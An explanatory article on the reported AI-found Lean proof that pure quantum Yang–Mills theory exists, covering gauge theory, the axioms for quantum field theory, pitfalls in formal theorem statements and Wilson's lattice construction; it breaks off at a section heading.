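# The Lean formalization of OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists

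## What OpenAI announced and what a Lean proof can settle

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework physicists use to describe every known fundamental force except gravity. Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced it in 1954. For the next seven decades, nobody could prove that the quantum version, which is the one physicists use, exists as a consistent mathematical object in four-dimensional spacetime. On 26 October 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the force field without quarks or other matter. The proof is also written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

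### Gauge fields

A gauge field is a rule for comparing quantities at different places. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese column on the announcement, explains the idea with clocks. If every clock in the world moves forward by an hour, Beijing is still an hour behind Tokyo and nothing real has changed. The gauge principle is stronger, because it requires that the laws of physics should stay the same even if each place resets its clock independently. If a particle then carries a clock from Beijing to Tokyo, its reading means nothing in Tokyo without a rule for how the settings differ along the way. The gauge field is this rule, and it fills spacetime and varies from point to point. It turns the hand of the particle's clock as the particle travels, and physicists observe that turning as a force.

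In electromagnetism, each clock has one hand on one dial. Two turns of the hand give the same result in either order, and mathematicians call a collection of such turns abelian. Yang and Mills replaced the hand with a pointer that can turn in several directions, so the order matters. If you tip a book forwards and then spin it to the left, it ends up in a different position than if you spin it first. The allowed turns make up the theory's gauge group. The groups SU(2) and SU(3), which physicists use for the nuclear forces, are non-abelian.

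The difference comes down to two terms in an equation. Write A₁ and A₂ for the gauge field in two directions, and ∂₁ and ∂₂ for rates of change along them. Leaving out constants, the strength of the field in the plane of those directions is

F₁₂ = ∂₁A₂ − ∂₂A₁ + A₁A₂ − A₂A₁.

In electromagnetism the A's are ordinary numbers, so the last two terms cancel. In a non-abelian theory they are matrices, and A₁A₂ generally differs from A₂A₁, so the terms remain. The energy of the field depends on the square of F, so it contains products of three and four A's, and these products make the field interact with itself.

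Two beams of light pass through each other almost undisturbed because photons, the particles of light, carry no electric charge. Gluons, which hold quarks together inside the proton, do carry the charge that their own force acts on, so they interact with each other. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, compares them to two streams of liquid that meet, form eddies and push each other off course. Because of this interaction, the force between quarks does not fade with distance as the electric force does. As a quark and an antiquark are pulled apart, the field between them stores more and more energy, like a stretched string, until there is enough to create a new quark–antiquark pair.

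### Seventy years without a proof

According to DoNews, when Yang presented the theory at Princeton in February 1954, Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, asked what mass its particles had, and Yang could not answer. The equations appeared to require charged particles without mass, which nobody had ever seen. Pauli had reached similar equations earlier but had not published them for that reason. Yang and Mills did publish. In 2019, Yang said they had done so because the theory was very beautiful and because field theory already worked without a precise mathematical description.

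Physicists dealt with the problem of the masses in the 1960s and 1970s, but not with the foundations. Calculations in quantum field theory repeatedly produce infinities. Physicists remove them by renormalization, a procedure that subtracts one infinity from another and compares the finite remainder with experiment. For electromagnetism, the results agree with experiment to about ten decimal places. For the strong nuclear force, approximate calculations work well at very short distances, where quarks behave almost as free particles, but become unreliable at longer distances. There, physicists use computer simulations that replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points.

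None of this requires a proof that the exact theory exists. According to *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), the shortcuts rarely matter in practice, and physicists would miss a rigorous definition only if they had to convince sceptics in a disputed corner case. Few people worked on the problem despite its prestige, because most physicists did not know enough of the mathematics, most mathematicians did not know enough of the physics, and it looked too hard and not urgent enough to build a career on.

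To prove that a quantum field theory exists, mathematicians must construct it and show that it meets every condition in its definition. The conditions DoNews lists are a space of all possible states, operators on that space that represent measurable quantities, a lower limit on energy, and a vacuum that respects all the symmetries. Mathematical physicists had formulated such conditions as precise axioms and constructed theories simpler than Yang–Mills that satisfy them. The difficulty with Yang–Mills is that a field has a value at every point of spacetime, so infinitely many quantities vary and interact. The calculations are well defined on a finite grid, but nobody had shown that the results converge to a theory as the grid becomes finer and the region it covers grows without bound. The mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban made partial progress on this in the 1980s.

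### The Millennium problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. One of them is to prove that, for any compact simple gauge group, a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on four-dimensional Euclidean space and has a mass gap greater than zero.

Most of the words in that sentence rule out an easier problem. "Compact simple" is a technical condition on the gauge group, which SU(2) and SU(3) both satisfy, and "any" requires a proof for every such group. Euclidean space is spacetime with time treated as a fourth direction of space, which is a standard way to make the mathematics better behaved. The theory must be defined on the whole of this space, which has no edges. "Non-trivial" excludes theories whose particles never interact. These free theories can satisfy the usual axioms, so meeting the axioms is not enough to make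 something Yang–Mills theory.

The second half of the problem is the mass gap, a positive minimum difference in energy between the vacuum, which is the state of lowest energy, and every other state. A theory could meet every condition for existence and still lack a gap, because it could have states with energies arbitrarily close to the vacuum's. The gap also matters for physics because the strong force acts only over about the width of a nucleus, whereas a force carried by massless particles should reach much further.

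OpenAI's result concerns existence. Nobody has proved the mass gap, and as Antipov notes, nobody has won the million dollars.

### The announcement of 26 October 2026

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three discoveries, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory. The Yang–Mills result was part of the third, which appeared under the heading of the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and "completions of the Standard Model". Pure Yang–Mills theory is the first step in that chain of claims, and its Lean proof was the first to go to outside reviewers. According to DoNews, OpenAI presented the result as the completion of Balaban's programme, saying that the model had extended the argument from a finite region to an infinite one and obtained a self-interacting gauge field in continuous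 four-dimensional space.

DoNews also reports that the model produced its proof for pure Yang–Mills theory on 9 September 2026 and one for quantum chromodynamics on 18 September. It says the Lean formalization of the Yang–Mills part was complete on 16 October, ten days before the announcement. The Yang–Mills result therefore has two proofs, an informal one in ordinary mathematical prose and a formal one in code.

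Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had also been working on the problem with AI tools and had posted unfinished work online. According to 4gravitons, OpenAI's rough timeline puts its own result before that posting.

The announcement was unusual because the public could not read the proof. OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts would still have to turn into understanding, and it asked outside scientists to act as "shepherds" for each result. The three groups of shepherds each recommended a different way to release the material, and physics was the only one of the three fields in which nothing became public that day. Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that five physicists had received the proof and that nobody else outside the company could see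 it.

Those five are Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, who make up the Gross committee, named after its chair. Gross is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, and KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the group as a collaboration to interpret an AI result. He shared the 2004 Nobel Prize for discovering why quarks behave almost freely at short distances, which is a property of Yang–Mills theory, but he is not known for rigorous constructions of it. 4gravitons sees OpenAI's approach to him as a bid for approval from a pillar of the profession, which seems fair. The committee does have the relevant expertise, though. Jaffe is a leading figure in making quantum field theories mathematically consistent, and he co-wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem. Douglas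 has followed progress on it for twenty years and had already done this kind of formal work himself. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) constructed a free field theory in four dimensions in Lean and proved that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. Klebanov and Nekrasov are mathematically minded theorists with no obvious earlier connection to the existence problem.

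### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant in one. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and the program either accepts a proof or reports where it fails. Here is a complete example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

theorem isEven_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
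    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line is a definition. A natural number n is even if there is a natural number k with n = 2k. (`Nat` is Lean's name for the natural numbers, and `Prop` marks something that can be true or false.)

The next two lines, up to the `:=`, are the statement of the theorem: if m and n are even numbers, then m + n is even. The labels `hm` and `hn` stand for the assumptions that m is even and that n is even.

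Everything after the first `by` is the proof. Because m and n are even, there are numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. The number a + b then shows that m + n is even, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). This equation is the distributive law, which Lean's library already contains as `Nat.mul_add`.

These proof lines are instructions that Lean follows to build a full proof in a small logical language, with every step spelled out. Lean then passes the proof to its kernel, the small component that checks every proof against a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a student or an AI model wrote the instructions, and however clumsy they are. Readers can therefore trust a Lean proof from a secret model without trusting the model, as long as they trust the kernel and the few assumptions it starts from.

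An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will continue as though the proof were there. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem assumes without proof, including any `sorry`, so a reader can check for missing proofs without following the argument. For uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a formalization of four existence theorems about the equations of fluid flow, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.

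Serious projects also rely on Mathlib, the main shared library of formalized mathematics for Lean, which supplies thousands of definitions and theorems. A research-level theorem may therefore depend on many definitions, some from Mathlib and some written for the project. Its formal statement consists of the theorem together with all the definitions it uses.

### Whether the proof is valid and whether the theorem is the right one

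If the definition of `IsEven` in the example used `k` instead of `2 * k`, every natural number would count as "even", since every number equals itself. The theorem would keep its name and read exactly as before, and the kernel would accept a slightly shorter proof of it. The theorem would be true and the proof valid, but it would no longer be a theorem about even numbers.

Anyone can spot this in a seven-line file, but it is far easier to miss with Yang–Mills theory, and it has already happened there. The package *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* contains an attempt to state the Clay problem formally, and its documentation lists the attempt's flaws. The Lie algebra, which should describe very small turns in the gauge group, lacks the bracket, the operation that measures how much the order of two turns matters. The group that should express the symmetries of relativity can be any group.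 A two-dimensional toy model is enough to satisfy the existence statement. Someone could therefore prove that statement in Lean without using `sorry` and still learn nothing about four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory.

A Lean proof of existence raises the questions of whether the proof is valid and whether the formal statement means what OpenAI announced. A computer can answer the first, given the code and a sound kernel. To answer the second, people who know the physics and the mathematics must read the definitions and sometimes argue about them.

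The second question takes more work for some problems than for others. On 8 September 2026, seven weeks before the Yang–Mills announcement, OpenAI announced a solution to another Clay problem, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that a check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Navier–Stokes equations are explicit, and the problem concerns how their solutions behave. For Yang–Mills, mathematicians must first decide what counts as a quantum Yang–Mills theory. For this reason, 4gravitons had expected AI to leave the problem alone for a while. The difficulty had seemed partly social, since one person in the field might be convinced of having solved the problem while another was equally convinced that the solution was no good.

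The committee divided its work in the same way. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described their task as checking that the Lean definitions and problem statements match the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agrees with the informal one. By 25 November, they had written in a later statement under the same title that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission then passed.

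## How to state in Lean that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists

There is no agreed definition of quantum Yang–Mills theory to copy into Lean. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, Jaffe and Witten wrote that mathematicians lacked even a "precise definition of quantum gauge theory in four dimensions". They gave their requirements in prose and referred readers to textbooks for the details. A Lean statement must spell out those details, so whoever writes it must decide which requirements to include and turn each into a formula.

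Such a statement can be very long. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret claims about Lean proofs, gives two examples. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, in Lean takes over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. According to the post, by far the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem.

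That reasoning works for a classification because a wrong definition would probably make the list of groups incomplete, and then the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But every requirement forgotten in an existence theorem makes the theorem easier to prove, so a proof doesn't show that the definitions are right.

### The Wightman axioms

In the 1950s, Arthur Wightman formulated the oldest widely used definition of a quantum field theory. In his axioms, the states of the theory form a Hilbert space, a space of vectors with lengths and angles, and physicists compute probabilities from the squared lengths. The symmetries of special relativity act on this space, and no state has negative energy. Exactly one state, the vacuum, stays the same under all the symmetries. If no light signal could connect two points, the order in which an experimenter measures the fields there makes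 no difference.

These conditions are difficult to verify directly for a theory with interactions, so mathematicians usually work in Euclidean space, where the formulas are easier to work with. A state with energy E changes in time by the factor e^(−iEt), which oscillates. Substituting t = −iτ turns this factor into e^(−Eτ), which shrinks as τ grows. τ then acts as a fourth direction of space.

In Euclidean space, the quantum theory reduces to a list of correlation functions called Schwinger functions. S₂(x, y) is the average of the product of the field's values at x and y, S₃ is the corresponding average for three points, and so on. In the 1970s Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found conditions under which such a list determines a quantum theory in ordinary spacetime.

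### The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms

*Regularity*, the most technical axiom, limits how fast the Schwinger functions can grow, both as points approach each other and as the number of points increases. Its inventors published their axioms in 1973 with a theorem that derived a Wightman theory from them. They had to correct the theorem in 1975, and the corrected version needs an extra condition on growth, as Douglas and colleagues explain.

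*Euclidean invariance* means that shifting or rotating all the points together does not change the Schwinger functions. No place or direction is special, including the direction that will later become time.

*Reflection positivity* is the axiom that makes the result a quantum theory. Let A be any expression built from field values at points with τ > 0, and let θA be the same expression at the mirror-image points, with each τ replaced by −τ. The axiom is

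⟨(θA)* A⟩ ≥ 0,

where the brackets denote an average and the star denotes complex conjugation. The left-hand side will become the squared length of a state. If it could be negative, the theory would predict negative probabilities.

A small example shows how the condition works. Take a field φ that depends only on τ, with S₂(τ, τ′) = e^(−m|τ − τ′|) for some m > 0, and let A = aφ(τ₁) + bφ(τ₂) for real numbers a and b. The distance from −τ₁ to τ₂ is τ₁ + τ₂, so the correlation between those points is e^(−mτ₁) times e^(−mτ₂). The whole average then becomes a perfect square,

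(a e^(−mτ₁) + b e^(−mτ₂))²,

which is never negative.

No quantum theory corresponds to a random field with correlation e^(−(τ − τ′)²), because the average can be negative. With τ₁ = 1/2, τ₂ = 1, a = 1 and b = −6, the average is e^(−1) − 12e^(−9/4) + 36e^(−4), or about −0.24. The random field is still a valid one and, as in the previous example, its nearby values vary together and its distant values hardly do.

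*Symmetry* means that reordering the points does not change the value of a Schwinger function. In ordinary spacetime this becomes Wightman's condition on measurements that no light signal could connect.

*Clustering* means that distant regions become independent. As one group of points moves far away from another, the correlation of all the points approaches the product of the two groups' separate correlations. This corresponds to having only one vacuum. The axiom does not require any particular rate of convergence, though a mass gap would make the convergence exponentially fast.

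To recover a Wightman theory, mathematicians treat each expression A as a vector and use the average in the reflection-positivity axiom as its squared length. They treat two vectors as equal if their difference has length zero, then add the missing limits to get a Hilbert space. Shifting everything by an amount s in the τ direction acts on the vectors as e^(−sH), where H is the energy operator, which has no negative values. Replacing s with i·t gives e^(−itH), which describes how a quantum system changes over time, and rotations that mix τ with the other directions become changes from one moving observer's coordinates to another's.

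Jaffe and Witten accept either set of axioms as a minimum for existence. The choice matters more in Lean because the theorem connecting them is a substantial piece of mathematics. In March 2026, Douglas and colleagues listed that theorem as one of the next things to formalize.

### Woit's objection to defining a theory by a measure

For their own theorem about the free field, Douglas and colleagues used a third set of axioms, from a book by James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe. These axioms start from a probability measure, which gives the probability of finding the field in any given collection of configurations. The Schwinger functions are averages under that measure. They are automatically symmetric because the order of multiplication does not matter for ordinary numbers. The measure must satisfy five axioms: analyticity, regularity, Euclidean invariance, reflection positivity and ergodicity,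 which takes the place of clustering.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected to this choice in *Formalization of QFT?* (2026), a post on his blog. Osterwalder and Schrader's own axioms do not involve a measure. Woit wrote that the free field would have been almost too easy with those axioms, since only reflection positivity takes any real argument. He said nearly all the work had gone into fitting the theory into a "measure-theoretical straight-jacket" that suits scalar fields, which have a single number at each point, but not the gauge fields and fermions of real physics. He added that this approach can produce only free scalar fields in four dimensions. He thought the field needed a different definition of a quantum field theory, and that formalizing the existing one would lead students to a dead end.

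Some comments under the post supported him. Erhard Seiler, who has worked on gauge theories since the 1970s, wrote that physics gives no reason to require a probability measure. The requirement excludes some legitimate theories, including gauge theories with a topological term, which makes the "probabilities" complex numbers. Others disagreed. Arnold Neumaier pointed out that the negative results in four dimensions apply only to theories built as limits of lattices in a particular way. Yoh Tanimoto argued that Wightman's axioms are close to the minimum for any relativistic quantum theory, and that the difficulty in four dimensions is technical.

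Douglas and his co-authors did not reply in the comments, but their paper partly answers the question. They write that Mathlib covers measures and probability fairly well, while its theory of operators on Hilbert spaces was not yet good enough for the other approaches. They also note that the measure for pure Yang–Mills theory is a probability measure, with no negative or complex weights.

This answers Seiler's point for pure Yang–Mills theory without the topological term. Woit also doubted that further work on Balaban's programme would make progress, but that doubt no longer holds after OpenAI's proof. His complaint about the definition holds up better, because the Glimm–Jaffe axioms describe a field whose values are numbers, and such a field does not describe the physical content of a gauge theory.

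### Which quantities a gauge theory can use

In the clock picture, the gauge field A is the rule for comparing clocks in different places. Resetting the clocks changes A without changing anything physical, so a correlation between the values of A at two points depends on how the clocks are set. The axioms need quantities that stay the same under every resetting, called gauge-invariant observables.

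One kind comes from the field strength F, also called the curvature. If the resetting at a point is a matrix g, then F there changes to gFg⁻¹. The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, does not change when a factor moves from the front of a product to the back. So

Tr(gFg⁻¹ gFg⁻¹) = Tr(gFFg⁻¹) = Tr(FF),

and Tr F² is the same for every setting of the clocks. It is also local, which means that it depends only on the field near one point.

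A Wilson loop is the other main kind of gauge-invariant quantity. It records the turn U that the clock's pointer has made after being carried around a closed path. Resetting the clock at the starting point changes U to gUg⁻¹, and again the trace stays the same. Together, the Wilson loops for all closed paths contain all the gauge-invariant information in the field.

Jaffe and Witten chose local fields. They wrote that a proof of existence should construct quantum fields corresponding to the gauge-invariant polynomials in F and its covariant derivatives, which are rates of change that take the resetting into account. These fields fit Wightman's axioms because each has a value near a point. Seiler thinks the official problem leaves out a difficulty, because it is not clear that local fields capture everything physical about a theory such as quantum chromodynamics.

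Wilson loops contain more information but do not fit the standard axioms. In 1982 Seiler published a set of axioms for them, based on discussions with Fröhlich and Osterwalder. He now calls them somewhat ugly, and nobody proved that they lead back to a quantum theory in ordinary spacetime. *Closed formula for Wilson loops for SU(N) Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* points out that the usual framework assumes two fields can be added to get another field, but gauge fields up to resetting form a curved space with no such addition. It proposes axioms for that space and shows that two-dimensional Yang–Mills theory satisfies them. *An axiomatic approach to quantum gauge field theory* does the same with a similar set. Yang–Mills theory is simple enough to solve in two dimensions, so these results do not show that either set would be practical in four.

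The choice of observable also limits the choice of axioms. F has units of one over length squared, so the correlation of Tr F² at two points a distance r apart should grow roughly as 1/r⁸ when r is small. In four dimensions, a thin shell at distance r has volume proportional to r³, so summing the correlation over a small region means integrating r³/r⁸ down to r = 0, which gives infinity. The Glimm–Jaffe regularity axiom does not allow such strong growth. A theorem with Tr F² as the field therefore has to be stated with Schwinger functions at separate points, as Osterwalder and Schrader did. A measure can still describe Wilson loops or the gauge field itself, but this requires other axioms.

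### An existence theorem that the free field satisfies

Suppose an author ignores these difficulties and writes the shortest statement that looks right. In Lean it might read as follows, where `FieldSpace` stands for the possible configurations of a field with one number at each point of four-dimensional space, and `OSAxioms` for the five Glimm–Jaffe axioms:

```lean
structure YangMillsTheory (G : Type) [Group G] where
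  μ : Measure FieldSpace
  isProbability : IsProbabilityMeasure μ
  satisfiesOS : OSAxioms μ

theorem yangMills_exists (G : Type) [Group G] :
    Nonempty (YangMillsTheory G) :=
  ⟨{ μ := freeField
     isProbability := freeField_isProbability
     satisfiesOS := freeField_satisfiesOS }⟩
```

The `structure` defines a Yang–Mills theory with gauge group G as a measure together with proofs that it is a probability measure and that it satisfies the axioms. `Nonempty` means that at least one such theory exists. The last three lines supply one, the free field, whose particles never interact.

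The free field satisfies the axioms. It is Gaussian, the infinite-dimensional version of a bell curve, so its two-point correlation determines everything else about it. That correlation depends only on the distance between the points, which gives Euclidean invariance, and it decays as they move apart, which gives clustering. Reflection positivity follows from splitting the field into waves in the three spatial directions. A wave with momentum p has a correlation in the τ direction proportional to e^(−ω|τ − τ′|), where ω = √(p² + m²), the same form that produced a perfect square in the small example. Douglas and colleagues have proved all of this in Lean, so someone could replace the names in the sketch with real code.

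The group G never appears in the body of the definition, so the same proof works for SU(3), for the rotations of a circle, or for a group with one element. Adding a mass gap to the definition would not exclude this free field, because its particles have mass m and it therefore has a gap of size m. The new theorem would then appear to solve the whole Millennium problem.

An author could try to make G matter by requiring the theory to have G as a symmetry, but this would still allow theories whose particles do not interact. For SU(3), eight copies of the free field would satisfy this requirement, since the group can rotate the copies into one another.

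### Two flawed statements

The Yang–Mills statement in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* is more elaborate than this sketch but has the same weakness. Besides the missing bracket and the arbitrary symmetry group, it stores the gauge field A and its curvature F as separate data without requiring F to be the curvature of A, so an author could set F to zero and choose any A. It also wrongly ties the theory's energies to an operator that has an upper limit, although a quantum field theory has states of arbitrarily high energy.

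Before September 2026, no theory could satisfy the definition because its axiom on the uniqueness of the vacuum contradicted itself, so the existence statement was false. Once the maintainers had repaired that axiom, the two-dimensional toy model satisfied the definition. After a review in September, they marked it as incomplete and removed the placeholder for a proof. They say that writing a faithful version would be a substantial project.

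*New Member* (Washburn, 2025), a July 2025 thread on the Lean community's Zulip forum, announced a proof of both existence and the mass gap in 9,250 lines of code. The proof was based on "Recognition Science", Washburn's own framework. The accompanying record, *Yang-Mills* (2025), described it as "fully formalised" and "axiom-free". Within an hour, Eric Wieser replied that Lean rejected the code, and three days later Michael Rothgang reported that it still did not compile.

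The theorem statements would have been a problem even if the code had compiled. Fred Rajasekaran quoted one theorem, `OS_to_Wightman`, which should have covered the difficult step from Euclidean space to ordinary spacetime. Its conclusion was that there is a Wightman theory for which `True` holds, and `True` always holds. The proof supplied a theory with an empty list of quantum fields.

The main theorem had a similar problem. It stated that there are a Hilbert space H, a gauge field Φ and a number Δ with certain properties, and it expressed the mass gap as `has_mass_gap Δ`. That condition mentions neither H nor Φ, so it cannot mean that this theory has a gap of size Δ. The record also gives the gap as about 0.15 electronvolts, then matches it to quantum chromodynamics, "after physical dressing", at about 1.10 billion electronvolts, which is more than seven billion times as large.

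### What makes a theory Yang–Mills

A Lean statement therefore needs something besides the axioms to single out Yang–Mills theory. *SU(2) Yang-Mills* (2026), a paper on one possible route to a construction, lists this identification as work that remains even when all the axioms hold. Three candidate conditions are that the theory is not Gaussian, that it is a limit of Wilson's lattice theory, and that it behaves at short distances as physicists predict.

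The official problem requires a "non-trivial" theory, and the easiest way to formalize that word is to require that the field is not Gaussian. For a Gaussian field with average zero, the four-point function is a sum of products of two-point functions:

S₄(1,2,3,4) = S₂(1,2)S₂(3,4) + S₂(1,3)S₂(2,4) + S₂(1,4)S₂(2,3).

A theory that violates this equation is not Gaussian, and the violation takes a line or two to state in Lean. Requiring this violation rules out the free field in the sketch. But the test can't show that a theory of gauge-invariant fields interacts, because those fields are products of more basic ones. For example, if a free field φ has two-point function C, then its square, with the average subtracted, has three-point function 8C(x,y)C(y,z)C(z,x). A Gaussian field with average zero has a three-point function of zero, so the square is not Gaussian, even though nothing in the theory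 interacts.

The same thing happens with electromagnetism. Eight copies of the free electromagnetic field have as many components as the gauge field of SU(3), and the sum of their squared field strengths can serve as Tr F². That sum is not Gaussian either, so the eight fields would count as "non-trivial" Yang–Mills theory even though they don't interact.

A link to the lattice makes the gauge group G part of the construction instead of a label. Wilson replaced spacetime with a grid, put an element of G on each edge, and gave each arrangement a probability that depends on the product of the elements around each of the smallest squares. According to Jaffe and Witten, the lattice theory also satisfies reflection positivity, a major advantage because few methods can restore that property once an approximation has lost it. *Yang-Mills for probabilists* (2018) describes constructing Yang–Mills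 theory as a probability problem about limits of lattice theories.

Defining the theory as "a limit of the lattice theory" is still too weak. With a compact gauge group, the value of a Wilson loop stays between fixed bounds. Any bounded sequence of numbers has a convergent subsequence, and a standard argument extends this to countably many loops at once. So some limit always exists, and proving this takes no knowledge of Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe and Witten explicitly exclude such an argument unless the author also establishes the limit's properties.

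The limit can also lose all correlations between separate points. Douglas and colleagues note that when the coupling, which sets the strength of the interaction, is very strong, the lattice theory has a mass gap, so its correlations fall off exponentially with the number of grid steps. Suppose they fall as e^(−n/k) after n steps. On a grid with spacing a, two points at physical distance r are r/a steps apart, so their correlation is e^(−r/(ak)). If the coupling stays fixed, so does k, and this correlation vanishes at every distance as a goes to zero. The coupling therefore has to change with the spacing, and a definition based on the lattice must specify how.

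Even then, interactions on the lattice may disappear in the continuum limit. Mathematicians have proved that this happens to the standard self-interacting scalar field in four dimensions, which becomes Gaussian whatever the coupling. Physicists expect Yang–Mills theory to remain interacting, but a definition that mentions only the lattice would leave this as an untested assumption.

Jaffe and Witten's own criterion is that, at short distances, the correlations of the gauge-invariant fields agree with the predictions of asymptotic freedom, the weakening of the force as distances shrink. Those predictions include a stress tensor, a field that gives the density and flow of energy and momentum. They also include an operator product expansion, a rule that replaces two fields at nearby points with a sum of single fields, whose coefficients grow in a prescribed way as the points approach each other.

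This criterion catches the eight copies of electromagnetism. Their version of Tr F² has a two-point correlation proportional to 1/r⁸. In Yang–Mills theory the force weakens slowly as r shrinks, and the predicted correlation is proportional to

1 / (r⁸ (log(1/rΛ))²),

where Λ is a constant that sets the scale of the theory. The logarithm comes from the interaction, and no free theory has it.

It is also the hardest criterion to write in Lean. Textbook predictions are infinite series that usually diverge, so the statement has to describe how small the error becomes, as r goes to zero, when the series is cut off after a certain number of terms. The author must choose that number, and the leading term above would not be enough, because adding a few kinds of quark leaves its form unchanged and affects only the smaller corrections. The author also has to decide which quantum field the prediction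 is about, because Jaffe and Witten point out that renormalization prevents a natural one-to-one match between classical expressions such as Tr F² and quantum fields.

An author can combine these criteria, for example by building the theory as a limit of Wilson's lattice and then proving that the limit has the right short-distance behaviour. How much of this a Lean statement must include to count as a statement about Yang–Mills is a matter of judgment. The Gross committee found OpenAI's first formal theorem a bit too weak in how it identified the theory as Yang–Mills.

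## How the proof passes from a lattice to continuous spacetime

Antipov reported on 12 November that OpenAI's proof divides spacetime into tiny cells, describes the quantum field on the resulting lattice and then shrinks the cells towards zero size. Physicists have worked this way since 1974, when Kenneth Wilson published a lattice version of Yang–Mills theory. The lattice version is easy to define, and nearly all the difficulty lies in shrinking the cells.

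### Wilson's lattice theory

The lattice is a four-dimensional grid with spacing a and L points in each direction. Its opposite sides are joined, so it has no edge. Wilson assigned an element U of the gauge group to each link between neighbouring points. U describes how the pointer of a clock turns as the clock moves from one end of the link to the other. Moving the clock backwards turns the pointer by U⁻¹. For SU(3), each U is a 3 × 3 complex matrix with eight free parameters.

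The shortest closed path runs around a single square of the grid, which physicists call a plaquette. Multiplying the four link elements along the way gives the plaquette's total turn, U_p. Up to this point, a lattice theory needs only a few lines of Lean. The following sketch illustrates the definitions and does not come from OpenAI's code:

```lean
abbrev Site (L : ℕ) := Fin 4 → ZMod L

def step {L : ℕ} (x : Site L) (i : Fin 4) : Site L :=
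  Function.update x i (x i + 1)

def plaquette {L : ℕ} {G : Type} [Group G]
    (U : Site L → Fin 4 → G) (x : Site L) (i j : Fin 4) : G :=
  U x i * U (step x i) j * (U (step x j) i)⁻¹ * (U x j)⁻¹
```

`Site L` is the set of grid points, each with four coordinates that wrap around after L steps. `step x i` is the neighbour of x in direction i. The configuration `U` assigns a group element to every point and direction, and `plaquette` multiplies two of these elements and the inverses of two others.

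Wilson gave every configuration a probability proportional to e^(−S), where the action S is

S = (2/g²) Σ (N − Re Tr U_p).

The sum runs over all plaquettes, N is the size of the matrices, Re takes the real part, and g is the coupling. If U_p is the identity matrix, its trace is N and the plaquette adds nothing to S. The further U_p is from the identity, the larger S becomes and the less likely the configuration is. When g is small, this effect is so strong that U_p stays close to the identity for almost all plaquettes.

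To see the connection with the continuous theory, write each link element as U = e^(aA), where A is a smoothly varying gauge field. Multiplying four such exponentials around a plaquette in directions 1 and 2 gives approximately e^(a²F₁₂), where F₁₂ is the field strength. The trace of F₁₂ is zero for SU(N), so the first term that matters is the quadratic one:

N − Re Tr U_p ≈ −½ a⁴ Tr F₁₂².

The right-hand side is positive because the squares of these matrices have negative trace. Each grid cell has volume a⁴, so the sum over plaquettes approximates an integral of F² over spacetime, which is the classical Yang–Mills action.

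The average of any quantity O is then an ordinary integral,

⟨O⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ O(U) e^(−S(U)) dU, with Z = ∫ e^(−S(U)) dU.

Here dU is the Haar measure, which spreads probability evenly over the group on every link. The normalizing constant Z is the partition function. A grid with L points in each direction has 4L⁴ links, so for SU(3) the integral has 32L⁴ variables, or about 34 million when L is 32. The integral is still finite because a compact group has finite total volume and e^(−S) never exceeds 1, so there are no infinities to subtract on a fixed grid.

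In *lgt*, Douglas and Rajasekaran (2026) formalized this setup in Lean for U(n), the group of n × n unitary matrices. They proved that Z is positive and that gauge transformations leave S unchanged. They also proved that the lattice theory in d dimensions has a mass gap when the coupling is strong enough that 2/g² is less than 1/(32n(d−1)). The correlation between Re Tr U_p for two plaquettes is then at most a constant times e^(−mr), where m is positive and r is the distance between the plaquettes in grid steps.

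The proof uses a method that Roland Dobrushin published in 1968. When 2/g² is small, changing the element on one link barely alters the probabilities on the links that share a plaquette with it, and the combined effect on them is at most some number α < 1. The effect on their neighbours is then at most α², and after k steps it is at most α^k. Each step from link to link can cover two grid steps, so m = −½ ln α.

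For 3 × 3 matrices in four dimensions, the condition is that 2/g² is below 1/288. Physicists usually quote 6/g² for SU(3), and the equivalent limit on that quantity is about 0.01. Their simulations use values around 6, and the continuum limit requires 6/g² to go to infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the large values needed for a construction in continuous spacetime.

### How the coupling depends on the spacing

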